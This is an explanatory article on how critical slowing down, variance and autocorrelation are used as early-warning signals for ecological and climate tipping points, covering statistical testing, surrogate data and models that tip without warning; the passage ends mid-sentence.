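# Testing early-warning signals for tipping points that have not yet happened

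## Why some systems slow down before they tip

A tipping point is a threshold beyond which a small further change moves a system into a different, self-sustaining state. Ecologists use the term for lakes that turn from clear to murky and for fish stocks that collapse, and climate scientists use it for ice sheets and ocean currents. The Sahara may have passed a tipping point between 5,000 and 6,000 years ago, when its vegetation collapsed after thinning gradually for thousands of years. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) recount this history, which is based on dust in a sediment core taken near the African coast. Researchers call a large, lasting change of this sort a regime shift, a broader term than tipping point because it applies whatever the cause.

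Regime shifts are hard to foresee because a system's average condition may hardly change beforehand. Many researchers therefore study the fluctuations around the average. Theory predicts that some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point, which is known as critical slowing down. Slower recovery makes the fluctuations wider, which increases their variance. It also makes each measurement more like the one before it, which increases the lag-1 autocorrelation (the correlation between neighbouring measurements in a series). An early-warning signal is a rise in such a statistic, interpreted as a sign that a tipping point is near.

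### Stable states, feedback and hysteresis

A marble at the bottom of a dish is in a stable state. When pushed aside, it rolls back, quickly if the sides are steep and slowly if they are shallow. A tray with two hollows separated by a ridge has two stable states, one in each hollow. The top of the ridge is an unstable state, where the marble could balance in principle, but any nudge would send it down one side or the other. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) uses much the same picture. The steepness of the sides represents the feedbacks that pull a system back after a disturbance, and as those feedbacks weaken, the hollow gets shallower.

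A shallow lake can have two such hollows, a clear state and a murky one, each of which maintains itself. In the clear state, plants on the bottom hold the mud in place and take up nutrients, which keeps the water clear enough for the plants to get the light they need. In the murky state, algae and stirred-up mud shade the bottom, so plants cannot grow and the bare mud is easily stirred up again. If a little more fertiliser washes in from the surrounding fields every year, the hollow that holds the clear state gets shallower while the water still looks much the same. At some nutrient level that hollow disappears and the lake turns murky.

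The stable clear state and the unstable state on the ridge have met and vanished, which mathematicians call a fold, or saddle-node, bifurcation. A bifurcation is a value of some outside condition (here the nutrient load) at which a stable state appears, disappears or loses its stability.

Undoing the last year's pollution does not bring the clear water back. The murky state has its own hollow, which disappears only at a much lower nutrient level than the one at which the lake turned murky, so nutrients have to fall that far before the water clears. This dependence on the path taken is called hysteresis, and it is a large part of why people want a warning before the jump.

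### Deriving the signal

Close to a fold, very different systems follow nearly the same equation, which is the reason for hoping that one alarm might serve for both a lake and an ocean current. Thompson and Sieber (2010), in *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation*, work with the simplest version. In slightly different letters it is

dx = (m − x²) dt + s dW

Here x is the state of the system and m is the outside condition, measured as the remaining distance to the threshold at m = 0. The term dW represents random nudges (white noise), and s is their strength.

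Without noise, the state stops changing where m − x² is zero, at x = √m and x = −√m. Just above √m the expression is negative and x falls; just below √m it is positive and x rises, so √m is a stable state. Near −√m, x moves away on both sides, so that state is unstable. As m shrinks, the two states approach each other, and they merge at m = 0. When m is negative, m − x² is always negative, so x falls until the system reaches some other state that this equation leaves out.

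Next, push the system a small distance y away from √m. Its rate of change is now m − (√m + y)², which works out as −2√m·y − y². For a small push the y² hardly matters, and what remains is

dy/dt = −k y, with k = 2√m

The effect of the push therefore decays as exp(−kt), where k is the recovery rate. As m goes to zero, so does k, and the resulting slowdown in recovery is called critical slowing down.

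With noise included, random nudges add variance at a rate of s² per unit of time, while recovery removes it at a rate of 2k times the current variance. The two balance when the variance equals s²/(2k). The autocorrelation is the correlation between deviations measured a time Δt apart. A fraction exp(−kΔt) of the first deviation remains at the second measurement, and the rest of the second deviation is new noise unrelated to the first, so the correlation is exp(−kΔt). Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, base their forecast on these two formulas.

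The table below gives the values for one measurement per unit of time. The last column is the height of the barrier between the stable and the unstable state.

| Distance to threshold, m | Recovery rate, k | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Variance | Barrier height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.14 | 0.25 s² | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.5 s² | 0.17 |
| 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 2.5 s² | 0.0013 |

Much of the rise in variance comes near the threshold. The variance only doubles as m falls from 1 to 0.25, three quarters of the way to the threshold, then grows fivefold over most of the remaining distance.

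### How noise brings the jump forward

The barrier is the height of the ridge above the bottom of the hollow. If we write the equation as motion on a landscape of shape U(x) = −mx + x³/3, the ridge is at x = −√m and the bottom is at x = √m, so the barrier is U(−√m) − U(√m) = (4/3)m^1.5. It shrinks faster than the recovery rate k. When m falls from 1 to 0.25, k halves, but the barrier drops to an eighth of its original height.

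When the barrier is low, a chance run of nudges can push the system over it while the old state is still stable. For weak noise, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen give the average wait before this happens as (π/√m)·exp(8m^1.5/(3s²)). With s² = 0.1, the wait is about a trillion units of time at m = 1, which is effectively never, and about 180 units at m = 0.25. At m = 0.01 the formula no longer applies, and neither does the last row of the table, which gives fluctuations with a standard deviation of 0.5 in a hollow whose edge is only 0.2 away. The formulas for variance and autocorrelation drop the y² term, which is valid only while the fluctuations are small compared with the hollow. For that row to be realistic, s would have to be around 0.03 or less.

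The formulas also assume that m changes slowly, but a slow approach gives noise more time to make the system escape before the bifurcation. Thompson and Sieber simulated the equation with m drifting towards zero. With the noise strength set to 1 and a drift of 0.001 per unit of time, the probability of having escaped rose from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as m fell from about 2 to about 1, well before the bifurcation. A model of the monsoon in *Early-warning indicators in the dynamic regime* (2016) behaves similarly. Its bifurcation occurs about 98 years into the simulation, but the probability of having escaped reaches 50 per cent at about 40 years. Variance and autocorrelation do rise in that model, so the warning is sound, but a forecast that used the bifurcation as the date of the jump would be decades late.

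### Fold, transcritical and Hopf bifurcations

Slowing down can also occur near bifurcations other than the fold. *Technical Explanation of Slowing Down of Recovery Rates* (van Nes and Scheffer, 2007) gives the general reason. On one side of a bifurcation, the system returns to its state after a small push. At the bifurcation, the state neither attracts nor repels, so the recovery rate is zero. If the equations are continuous, the rate must decline continuously to zero rather than jump there.

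In a transcritical bifurcation, two states cross and exchange stability. For example, when a population's death rate overtakes its birth rate, zero becomes the stable state. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, class this bifurcation as non-catastrophic because the population declines smoothly to zero instead of jumping. But Van Nes and Scheffer list it among the catastrophic thresholds because crossing it in an ecological model usually means that a species dies out. In a Hopf bifurcation, a steady state gives way to a cycle. As the system approaches this point, disturbances cause oscillations that take longer and longer to die out. Thompson and Sieber call the supercritical form of the Hopf bifurcation safe because the cycle grows gradually from nothing and vanishes if conditions reverse. In the subcritical form, the system jumps, as it does at a fold.

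Recovery should slow before fold, transcritical and Hopf bifurcations alike, so slowing alone cannot show whether a jump or a gentle change is coming. The warning may even be clearer before a gentle change. The recovery rate falls with the square root of the remaining distance at a fold, but in direct proportion to that distance at a transcritical or Hopf bifurcation. Three quarters of the way to the threshold, the rate has therefore fallen to half its starting value at a fold and to a quarter in the other two cases. Van Nes and Scheffer note that recovery can also slow near a threshold where the system becomes more sensitive but no state loses its stability. Boettiger and colleagues collect models in which recovery does not slow before a bifurcation that leads to sudden collapse.

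Marconi, Alfaro-Bittner and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Slowing Down in a Real Physical System*, measured this slowing in a laser, which has a transcritical bifurcation at the threshold pump power where it starts to emit light. They disturbed the energy losses in the laser's cavity for one microsecond at a time and timed the response. The average response time was longest at the threshold, but these short disturbances gave no warning of it while the laser was still off. When they lengthened the disturbances to 2.5 microseconds, the response time rose as the power approached the threshold and peaked at 98 per cent of the threshold power.

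An earlier attempt had failed because the experimenters disturbed the pump power instead. Below the threshold, this disturbance affects only the number of excited atoms, whose recovery does not slow down. So even in a system with just two variables, a researcher can disturb the wrong one and see no slowdown.

### Tipping caused by noise or by speed

Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues (2011), in *Tipping points in open systems*, distinguish tipping at a bifurcation from two other mechanisms. One is noise-induced tipping, in which a random shock throws the system out of a state that is still stable, as when someone shakes the table and the marble jumps out of a dish that has kept its shape. The recovery rate stays the same until the marble leaves, so variance and autocorrelation are not expected to rise. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* (2016) describes the usefulness of warning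 signals for purely noise-induced tipping as debated, because the system does not approach a bifurcation. Real cases often combine mechanisms. Dakos and colleagues point out that when conditions drift towards a bifurcation under constant noise, the noise usually tips the system before it reaches the bifurcation, and slowing can still indicate the growing risk.

The other mechanism is rate-induced tipping, in which conditions change faster than the system can follow. Slide the dish slowly along the table and the marble goes with it, trailing a little behind the lowest point. Jerk the dish and the marble goes over the rim, although the dish has not changed shape. The equation from before shows how this works. Keep m fixed, but let the whole landscape move at a speed r in the direction that leaves the system lagging towards the ridge. Measured from the moving landscape, the position z obeys

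dz/dt = (m − r) − z²

This is the earlier equation with m − r in place of m. When r is less than m, the system keeps up and its recovery rate is 2√(m − r). When r is greater than m, the system tips. The critical speed is therefore r = m, as Ashwin and colleagues derive.

Whether a signal appears depends on how the speed changes. At a constant speed, the recovery rate is lower than at rest but has no trend. If the speed rises gradually towards the critical speed m, recovery slows as it does before a fold. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (2015) studies this kind of system with noise added and finds that variance and autocorrelation increase, but only some time after the movement has been at its fastest. This delay reduces the lead time, so I would not always call the increases an early warning.

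### Four conditions for a usable signal

The standard method therefore relies on certain conditions. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) sets out four, which users of the method do not always state.

For a system to slow down before it tips, the tipping must come from passage through a bifurcation at which a stable state loses its stability, and that passage must be slow compared with the system's own recovery. Recovery nearly stops at the threshold, so any steady drift eventually becomes too fast, as Thompson and Sieber note. When Marconi and colleagues ramped up the laser's pump power instead of holding it constant, recovery was therefore slowest after the threshold, at about the point where the laser switched on. That peak in the signal came too late to help anticipate the event. By their theory, the delay should have grown from 1.6 per cent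 past the threshold on the slowest of three ramps to 6.4 per cent on the fastest, and the measurements partly agreed.

The noise must be weak, so that it does not push the system over the barrier, and simple, because the variance formula assumes that each nudge is independent of the last. In a simplified model of the Atlantic's overturning currents, *Impact of spinning on the early-warning signs in non-Markovian stochastic systems* (2026) considers a form of correlated noise under which the variance does not diverge at the bifurcation, and so gives no warning. Noise with a fixed maximum size can also make the variance unreliable. *Anticipating bifurcations of random dynamical systems through tails of stationary densities* (2025) gives an example where the variance fails but a statistic built on the extremes of the fluctuations succeeds.

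Estimating the recovery rate requires enough data, of good enough quality and taken often enough. Slowing down makes this harder because, as Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen observe, a record of a given length holds fewer independent observations when neighbouring measurements become more alike.

Lastly, the system must be close enough to the threshold for the simple equation to hold, and the outside condition must be changing slowly and with a consistent trend. *On early-warning of full versus partial Atlantic overturning circulation collapse* (2025) shows that the relation k = 2√m fails further from the threshold, even in systems with a single variable, so a line drawn through early data can give the wrong date. Du Plessis and colleagues note that the trend can also break, for example when an outside pressure reverses or a small tipping event comes before the large one.

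If a system doesn't meet one of these conditions, the method can miss transitions or give false alarms. Du Plessis and colleagues also say that it is often unclear how to check whether a system meets them. This may be the more serious problem for using the method in practice.

### Origins of the idea, and the difficulty of testing it

Ecologists have suspected since the 1960s that ecosystems can change suddenly and without warning. At that time, according to Boettiger and colleagues, predicting a transition required the right model, which researchers could get only if they had already observed the transition. A symptom common to many systems offered a way around this. Gilmore wrote of "catastrophe flags" in 1981 (Kefi 2013), and in 1984 Wissel proved that recovery slows to zero near a threshold in any system of continuous differential equations. The idea was little used for two decades, until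 climate scientists and ecologists began to treat slowing down as a warning sign between about 2003 and 2006. In 2009 Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues brought together evidence from climate, ecosystems, epilepsy and financial markets in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, and argued that the same few signals might apply to all of them. A search by Dakos and colleagues found 887 publications on the subject from 2004 to early 2023, but only 11 from 1960 to 2004, one of which concerned bifurcations.

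Scheffer and colleagues noted that lakes, rangelands and patients go through transitions repeatedly, so people can learn from experience where the thresholds lie. They argued that a general warning signal would be most useful for the climate and the ocean circulation, which are single systems with few similar transitions to learn from. These are also the systems in which it is hardest to test whether the signal works. A test requires counting how often the signal appeared before a transition, how often a transition occurred without it, and how often it appeared but no transition followed. The first two counts are impossible for an event that nobody has recorded.

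Records from the distant past help only partly, because a researcher who picks out those that ended in a jump has selected the evidence by its outcome. *Probability of noise- and rate-induced tipping* warns against this mistake. Du Plessis and colleagues note that a forecast of tipping at some unspecified time cannot be tested, so waiting helps only if the warning gives a date. Researchers can test an early-warning signal on systems that do tip, and then argue that a system that has not yet tipped resembles them in the ways that matter. The four conditions are a fair list of those ways, and the strength of the argument depends on the evidence that the system meets them.

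## How a warning is computed and checked against chance

A researcher looking for an early-warning signal usually has one record of one system, and has to find out whether variance or autocorrelation has risen along it and whether chance could easily have produced the rise. *Methods for Detecting Early Warnings of Critical Transitions in Time Series* (Dakos, Carpenter and colleagues, 2012) sets out the standard procedure and tests it on simulated data with a known collapse. In the simulation, the grazing rate on a resource rose steadily over 1,000 time steps, and the resource collapsed at about step 970.

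### From a record to a trend

The calculation starts with choosing a variable. The laser described earlier showed no slowing when the experimenters disturbed the wrong quantity, and Du Plessis and colleagues note that the most informative variable is often impossible to measure.

The interval between measurements also affects how much the autocorrelation rises. In the earlier table, with one measurement per unit of time, halving the recovery rate from 2 to 1 raised the lag-1 autocorrelation from 0.14 to 0.37. With one measurement every five units, the same change would raise it from almost zero to only 0.007, because each disturbance dies out long before the next measurement.

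Computing autocorrelation also requires evenly spaced data, so researchers often fill gaps by interpolation, which places each new point on a line between its neighbours. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, warn that this adds autocorrelation that the system did not have. The problem is worse if the gaps cluster in one part of the record, because the artificial autocorrelation then has a trend.

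Changes in how people collect data can have a similar effect. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, produced false signals from artificial noise. When they interpolated between data points that became more numerous over time, variance rose and autocorrelation fell. When they averaged over a growing number of series, variance fell and autocorrelation rose. Requiring both indicators to rise together would rule out these two cases, but not a third. When the average climbed and the instrument recorded only values above a cut-off, both indicators rose without any slowing down. Layers of refrozen meltwater in ice cores are a record of this kind, since they form only when the surface gets warm enough to melt.

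The next step is to remove the trend. In a record that drifts upwards, neighbouring points lie on the same side of the window's average because of the drift, which inflates both variance and autocorrelation. Seasonal cycles have a similar effect. Dakos and colleagues smoothed the data by replacing each point with a weighted average of the surrounding measurements, then subtracted the resulting curve from the record. The result depends on the bandwidth, which is the width of the neighbourhood being averaged. Some of the drift remains if the bandwidth is too wide, but if it is too narrow, the curve follows the fluctuations the researcher wants to study, and subtracting it removes them. At small bandwidths, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) sometimes fell as the simulated collapse approached.

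Some researchers subtract each value from the next instead. This removes a straight-line trend but distorts the autocorrelation. For the simple recovering system of the previous section, it turns a lag-1 autocorrelation of a into −(1 − a)/2. A rise from 0.3 to 0.7 therefore becomes a rise from −0.35 to −0.15, which is half as large.

The next step is to choose a window. Dakos and colleagues kept the 970 steps before the collapse, a cut that someone monitoring a live system could not make, and used a window of half that length. They calculated the standard deviation and lag-1 autocorrelation for points 1 to 485, then for points 2 to 486, and so on to the end, which gave 486 values of each. A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one blurs the change. Boettiger and Hastings also point out that averaging over a window makes sense if the system stays the same within it, but the researcher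 is looking for evidence that the system is changing.

Kendall's tau reduces the 486 values to one number. It is the number of pairs of windows in which the later value is higher, minus the number in which it is lower, divided by the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for a series that always rises, −1 for one that always falls, and about 0 for one with no trend. For autocorrelation in the detrended grazing data, tau was 0.944.

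*Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) lists three weaknesses of tau. Nobody knows what value is high enough to indicate a coming bifurcation. Tau can be close to 1 when no bifurcation is coming, for instance if the random disturbances get stronger. It also gives no information about how far away the threshold is.

All these choices give a researcher many chances to find a rising trend. Dakos and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for windows from 25 to 75 per cent of the record and for a range of bandwidths, and autocorrelation rose in every combination. This check is useful only if the researcher reports all the results. If someone tries 20 independent combinations, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false result, the chance of at least one false result is 64 per cent. Real combinations overlap heavily, so the true figure is lower,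 though still above 5 per cent.

### How many points a window needs

An autocorrelation of a, estimated from n points, has a standard error of about √((1 − a²)/n). Suppose the true value rises from 0.3 in an early window to 0.7 in a later one that shares no points with it. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.91/n + 0.51/n) = √(1.42/n)

With 20 points per window, the standard error is 0.27, so the rise of 0.4 is about 1.5 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a rise at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. With 200 points per window, it is 0.084, and the same rise is about 4.7 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

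*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) recommends at least 30 to 50 points per window. With windows of that length, the rise from 0.3 to 0.7 is between 1.8 and 2.4 standard errors by this formula, so they are barely long enough to detect even a large change. A rise from 0.3 to 0.5 needs about 166 points per window to reach two standard errors. With one measurement a year, two separate windows of that length would take about 330 years.

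Variance is also hard to estimate from few points. With 20 independent points, the standard error is roughly a third of the estimate, and it is larger when neighbouring points are correlated. Boettiger and colleagues distinguish warnings missed for lack of data from transitions in which the system never slows down. More measurements can help only in the first case.

### Why the usual p-value is wrong

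Statistical software can easily compute a p-value for tau, which is the probability of a trend at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real trend. The usual calculation assumes that the values are independent. With 486 independent values and no real trend, tau would differ from zero by more than 0.06 only about one time in twenty, so almost any visible trend would be judged significant.

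The indicator values from a sliding window are far from independent. In the grazing example, neighbouring windows share 484 of their 485 points, and only the first and last windows have no points in common. An unusually large swing stays in the window for 485 steps, and the indicator drifts up or down as the swing enters and leaves. The 486 values contain about as much information as two or three independent ones. Boettiger and Hastings show a simulated stable system in which autocorrelation rose by chance, with a tau of 0.7. They add that, with enough data, this test will find a significant trend whether or not there is a warning signal.

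Moving the window in larger steps hardly helps. Steps of half a window would leave only three values in this example, and three unrelated values will rise in order by chance one time in six.

### Null models and surrogate data

Researchers get around the problem by simulating the values tau takes when no tipping point is approaching. They choose a null model and use it to generate many artificial records, called surrogate data. They analyze each surrogate with the same windows as the real record, so the overlap affects both alike. The p-value is the share of surrogates with a tau at least as high as the real record's. Lehnertz (2024) notes in *Time-series-analysis-based detection of critical transitions in real-world non-autonomous systems* that the number of surrogates limits how small the p-value can be. With 1,000 surrogates, the limit is about 0.001.

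The simplest way to make surrogates is to shuffle the measurements into a random order, but this is usually a bad method. Shuffling keeps the values and destroys their autocorrelation, so the surrogates fluctuate much faster than any real lake or ocean and rarely drift. An ordinary slow fluctuation in the real data then looks unusual by comparison.

Fourier phase randomisation produces surrogates that keep the real record's overall variance and autocorrelation. The researcher writes the record as a sum of sine waves, each with an amplitude (its height) and a phase (where its peaks fall), then replaces each phase with a random one and adds the waves up again. The overall variance and the autocorrelation at every lag depend only on the amplitudes, which stay the same. The surrogates don't keep the timing, so if the real record had its largest swings towards the end, theirs can come anywhere.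 Their values also tend towards a bell curve even if the original values were lopsided, but a refinement of the method corrects this.

A block bootstrap builds a surrogate by cutting the real record into blocks of neighbouring measurements, drawing blocks at random, with repeats allowed, and joining them until the surrogate is long enough. This preserves everything inside a block, including lopsided values and sudden bursts, but it shuffles the order of the blocks and breaks the link between neighbouring measurements at each join. Blocks therefore have to be longer than the system's memory, but short enough that the record yields a fair number of them.

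The third approach fits an equation. In a first-order autoregressive model, or AR(1), each value is a fixed fraction of the previous one plus fresh noise:

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

The researcher estimates a and the strength of the noise from the whole detrended record, then runs the equation with new random numbers. On average, the surrogates keep only the variance and lag-1 autocorrelation of the original. An AR(1) model cannot reproduce oscillations or a mix of fast and slow memory. An AR(2) model, which adds a term for the value before last, can reproduce either. Du Plessis and colleagues report an argument that AR(2) surrogates may be better than phase-randomised ones for records with gaps. The choice between the two has become part of a dispute over Atlantic data.

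Dakos and colleagues used a more general form of these equations to generate 1,000 surrogates for their grazing data. The rise in autocorrelation was significant, with a p-value of 0.001 or less. For the standard deviation, the p-value was 0.073 with their original window and bandwidth, so a researcher using the customary limit of 0.05 would have dismissed it, even though the record was long and clean and the system really was about to collapse.

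Even a significant result may not mean that a transition is approaching. All these kinds of surrogates come from systems whose properties stay constant. If a real record differs from them, something has probably changed, but the cause could be stronger disturbances or a new instrument. Lehnertz makes the general point that when a test rejects a null model, an approaching transition is only one of many possible causes. Failing to reject the null model does not show that it is correct.

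When many places are tested at once, false positives can cover large areas, because temperatures at neighbouring points rise and fall together. Rietkerk and colleagues took a climate simulation of the years 1120 to 1270, which include the great Samalas eruption of 1257, and tested each point on the globe separately at the 5 per cent level. Autocorrelation rose significantly over 20 per cent of the Earth's surface and variance over 24 per cent. After allowing for the link between neighbouring points, they found that a signal in that period would have to cover 30 per cent of the surface to count as significant, so neither result did. In periods with little volcanic activity, 13 per cent would be enough.

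### Comparing a stable model with a deteriorating one

Surrogates help control false alarms, but they don't show how many real transitions the method would miss. To estimate both error rates, Boettiger and Hastings replaced the search for a trend with a choice between two models. In one, the system recovers from disturbances at a constant rate. In the other, it moves at a steady speed towards a fold bifurcation, so its recovery slows.

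They fitted both models to a record by choosing the parameter values that made the data most probable. That highest probability is the model's likelihood, L, and the comparison rests on

δ = 2(log L_deteriorating − log L_stable)

A large δ favours the deteriorating model. To find out how large δ must be to count as evidence of deterioration, they simulated 500 new records from each fitted model and refitted both models to all 1,000 records. This gave one distribution of δ values for stable systems and another for deteriorating ones. The more these distributions overlap, the harder it is to tell the systems apart with that amount of data.

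An alarm threshold can be set at any value of δ. A low threshold catches most deteriorating systems but sets off many false alarms, and a high one does the opposite. Plotting the detection rate against the false-positive rate for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen deteriorating system has a higher δ than a randomly chosen stable one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation.

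Boettiger and Hastings did this for a simulated population, a laboratory population of the water flea *Daphnia* and an Antarctic ice-core record leading up to a climate shift. They ran the usual method, Kendall's tau for variance, on the same simulated records.

| Record | Points | Detected at 5% false alarms: variance | Detected at 5% false alarms: likelihood | False alarms at 90% detection: variance | False alarms at 90% detection: likelihood |
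|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 40 | 25% | 61% | 49% | 55% |
| *Daphnia* | 16 | 5% | 34% | 81% | 35% |
| Ice core | 121 | 5.4% | 100% | 93% | 0% |

For the *Daphnia* and the ice core, the trend in variance was barely better than guessing. The likelihood method did much better, but in the simulated population it gave slightly more false alarms than variance when both were set to catch 90 per cent of collapses.

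These are best-case figures, as Boettiger and Hastings acknowledge, because the simulated records came from the same two models that the test compares. The perfect score for the ice core shows that 121 points are enough to tell those two models apart, but not that the climate was approaching a fold. They also interpolated that record to match an earlier analysis, despite their own warning about interpolation.

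Masuda's method also compares models but needs only the variance. Variance should rise more and more steeply near a bifurcation, so the method fits both a curve of this kind and a straight line, and raises an alarm when the curve fits much better three times in a row. In 100 simulated approaches to a fold, it raised the alarm before the bifurcation every time. Its estimates of where the bifurcation lay were less reliable, and those made at the earliest alarms placed it far too close. The method also needs a lot of data. The simulations supplied 100 measurements at each of up to 50 known values of the outside condition, and few field records have nearly that many.

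When a system goes through many transitions, a researcher can also test whether a detector's score is better than chance. Lehnertz describes a technique from epilepsy research, where patients have repeated seizures. One version generates artificial detectors that raise alarms as often as the real one but at random times. Another shuffles the intervals between the real alarms. If the real detector's AUC is no higher than that of its random counterparts, its apparent success may reflect only how often it raises alarms. Lehnertz found only a few studies that reported better-than-chance detection in real time.

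### When most alarms are false

An ROC curve plots the detection rate among systems that tip against the false-positive rate among those that do not. Neither rate depends on how common tipping is, which is why Lehnertz cautions that a high area under the curve (AUC) can mislead when transitions are rare.

A test set with equal numbers of tipping and stable cases makes alarms look far more trustworthy than they would be in use, where tipping is rarer. For example, a detector might catch 80 per cent of the systems that tip and give a false alarm for 10 per cent of the rest. If 20 of 1,000 systems tip, it raises 16 true alarms and 98 false ones, so only 14 per cent of its alarms are right. If 500 tip, it raises 400 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 89 per cent are right.

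The same calculation can be done with odds. Before any alarm, the odds of tipping are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. An alarm is eight times as likely from a system that will tip as from one that will not (80 per cent against 10), so it multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 49. This is again a probability of 14 per cent, up from 2 per cent before the alarm. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 0.5 per cent, since only four of the 886 systems without an alarm will tip.

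Rietkerk and colleagues propose this calculation for climate tipping points and illustrate it with a simple model of the Atlantic's overturning currents that can tip or change smoothly. They suppose an observed tau of 0.3, which is significant at the 5 per cent level against random fluctuations. In their simulations, that value was about five times as likely before a smooth change as before a tipping point. If experts had put the probability of tipping at one in three, the signal should lower their estimate to 8.7 per cent. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the example shows that a statistically significant warning can be evidence against tipping when the rival explanation is more specific than chance.

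The weak point is the starting probability. There is only one Atlantic, so this probability can't be found by counting cases and has to come from climate models, evidence of past climates and expert judgement. Rietkerk and colleagues accept that these are uncertain and argue that it is better to state the figure openly. Anyone who leaves it out still assumes a starting probability, and often a generous one.

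### Time horizons and the price of a mistake

Counting true and false alarms also requires a deadline, because a warning without one can never turn out to be false. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore define a forecast as a statement that tipping will or will not begin within a fixed period, such as the next 20 years.

Such a forecast extrapolates the square of the recovery rate. Near a fold, this square falls in a straight line if conditions worsen steadily, and it reaches zero at the threshold. If it is now 0.40 and falls by 0.01 a year, it will be 0.20 in 20 years, so the forecast for that period is no tipping. In 50 years the line will be below zero, so the forecast is tipping. A cautious user could set the alarm to go off at 0.25 instead of zero, which would make the 20-year forecast a warning too. More systems tip within a longer horizon, so a larger share of alarms may be right, but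 the extrapolation also becomes less reliable.

The best alarm threshold depends on how much harm missed transitions and false alarms each do. One common choice is the point on the ROC curve nearest to perfect detection with no false alarms. This choice treats the two error rates as equally bad and ignores how rare tipping is. If a stricter threshold cut detection from 80 to 50 per cent and false positives from 10 to 1 per cent in the earlier example of 1,000 systems, there would be six more missed transitions and 88 fewer false alarms. The stricter threshold is therefore better only if a missed transition is less than about 15 times as harmful as a false alarm.

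The customary 5 per cent limit on false positives has no such reasoning behind it. Boettiger and Hastings call it perilous here because it implies that failing to predict a catastrophe is preferable to a false alarm. Rietkerk and colleagues agree that a low probability of tipping may justify an alarm if the consequences are severe enough. They also worry that false predictions of imminent tipping could undermine the case for cutting emissions, a harm that is hard to quantify.

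Even an accurate alarm is useful only to someone who can act on it. Du Plessis and colleagues credit this point to *Do early warning signals of tipping points lead to better decisions*, by Diekert and colleagues (2025). If an action costs nothing and can only help, people should take it without waiting for a warning. If an action is expensive but fully prevents the damage, an alarm with a 14 per cent chance of being right justifies it only when it costs less than 14 per cent of the damage.

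A warning can also come too late. If tipping will begin in eight years, and a government needs five years to decide and ten to carry out its decision, it cannot prevent tipping, although people could still prepare for the consequences. If the government does act in time and the system does not tip, the record will contain an alarm with no transition after it, which looks the same as a false positive.

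## Simulated ecosystems that tip without warning or warn without tipping

In a simulation, the researcher writes the equations and so knows whether a bifurcation is approaching. Dakos and colleagues chose simulated data for their guide because few real records contain a transition, and most of those that do lack clear evidence that it was a tipping point of the right kind.

### A grazed population that gives the expected warning

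Their data came from a standard model of a harvested population:

dx/dt = rx(1 − x/K) − cx²/(x² + h²)

Here x is the biomass of a resource such as grass. The first term is its growth, which is fastest per unit of biomass when the resource is scarce and stops at the carrying capacity K. The second term is the amount that grazers remove, which rises with biomass but levels off at c. Grazers take half of that maximum when biomass equals h. When biomass is well above h, grazers already eat about as much as they can, so a fall in biomass leaves each remaining plant more heavily grazed, and this feedback drives the collapse.

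Dakos and colleagues set r = 1, K = 10 and h = 1, then raised c from 1 to 2.677. At the stable states, where growth equals grazing, biomass declines gradually from 8.9 at c = 1 to 4.8 at the fold bifurcation, c = 2.604, and then drops to about 0.4. The resource recovers only if c falls below about 1.79.

The recovery rate k falls from 0.78 per time step at c = 1 to 0.47 at c = 2 and 0.19 at c = 2.5. The lag-1 autocorrelation, given by exp(−k), should therefore rise from 0.46 to 0.62 and then 0.83. It rose strongly in the simulated record, with a Kendall's tau of 0.911 even before detrending. In this run c passed the fold bifurcation at about step 957, so roughly the last dozen of the 970 points analyzed came after it.

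Dakos and colleagues got a less clear result from a noisier version of the same model, in which they made the noise five times as strong, added a small fluctuating inflow of biomass and raised c ten times more slowly. The resource flickered between its two states before settling in the lower one. Autocorrelation rose, but the standard deviation rose only until about step 8,000 of 10,000 and then declined.

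### Chaotic populations and spreading disturbances

The theory of slowing down assumes a system at a steady state, but some simulated ecosystems never settle into one. In a chaotic system, populations fluctuate irregularly within certain limits, even without noise. A small change in conditions can suddenly break those limits, an event mathematicians call a crisis. Since no steady state loses its stability beforehand, there is no reason to expect recovery to slow.

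Boettiger and colleagues describe an example from Hastings and Wysham's *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning* (2010). Three species in a food chain migrate between six patches of habitat, whose carrying capacity varies at random. If this variation is small, all three species coexist and their populations fluctuate chaotically. Slightly more variation drives the top predator extinct, and the other two species switch abruptly to a regular cycle. Neither the variance nor the skewness (lopsidedness) of any population changes beforehand, even though the environment is becoming more variable. In a model by Schreiber (2003), a chaotic prey population dies out when predation passes a threshold. As predation approaches that threshold, autocorrelation rises but variance falls.

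Other measures may still give a warning in such cases. Evers and colleagues (2024) argue that the range over which a chaotic system fluctuates can change in size, shape or position before a transition, and that the frequencies of its fluctuations can shift. To use these changes as warnings, a researcher would have to know which one to look for.

A landscape can also tip while each patch is still far from its own threshold. Boettiger and colleagues describe models of dryland vegetation in which neighbouring patches influence each other. Beyond a rainfall level called the Maxwell point, a single disturbed patch spreads until it converts the entire landscape. The Maxwell point may be far from the rainfall level at which an undisturbed patch would reach a fold, so there is no critical slowing down beforehand.

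### Slowing in a population that nobody counts

Even an ordinary fold bifurcation can give no visible warning. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, used a model of juvenile prey (J), adult prey (A) and a predator (P) that eats only adults. With their parameter values, and q for the predator's death rate, it is

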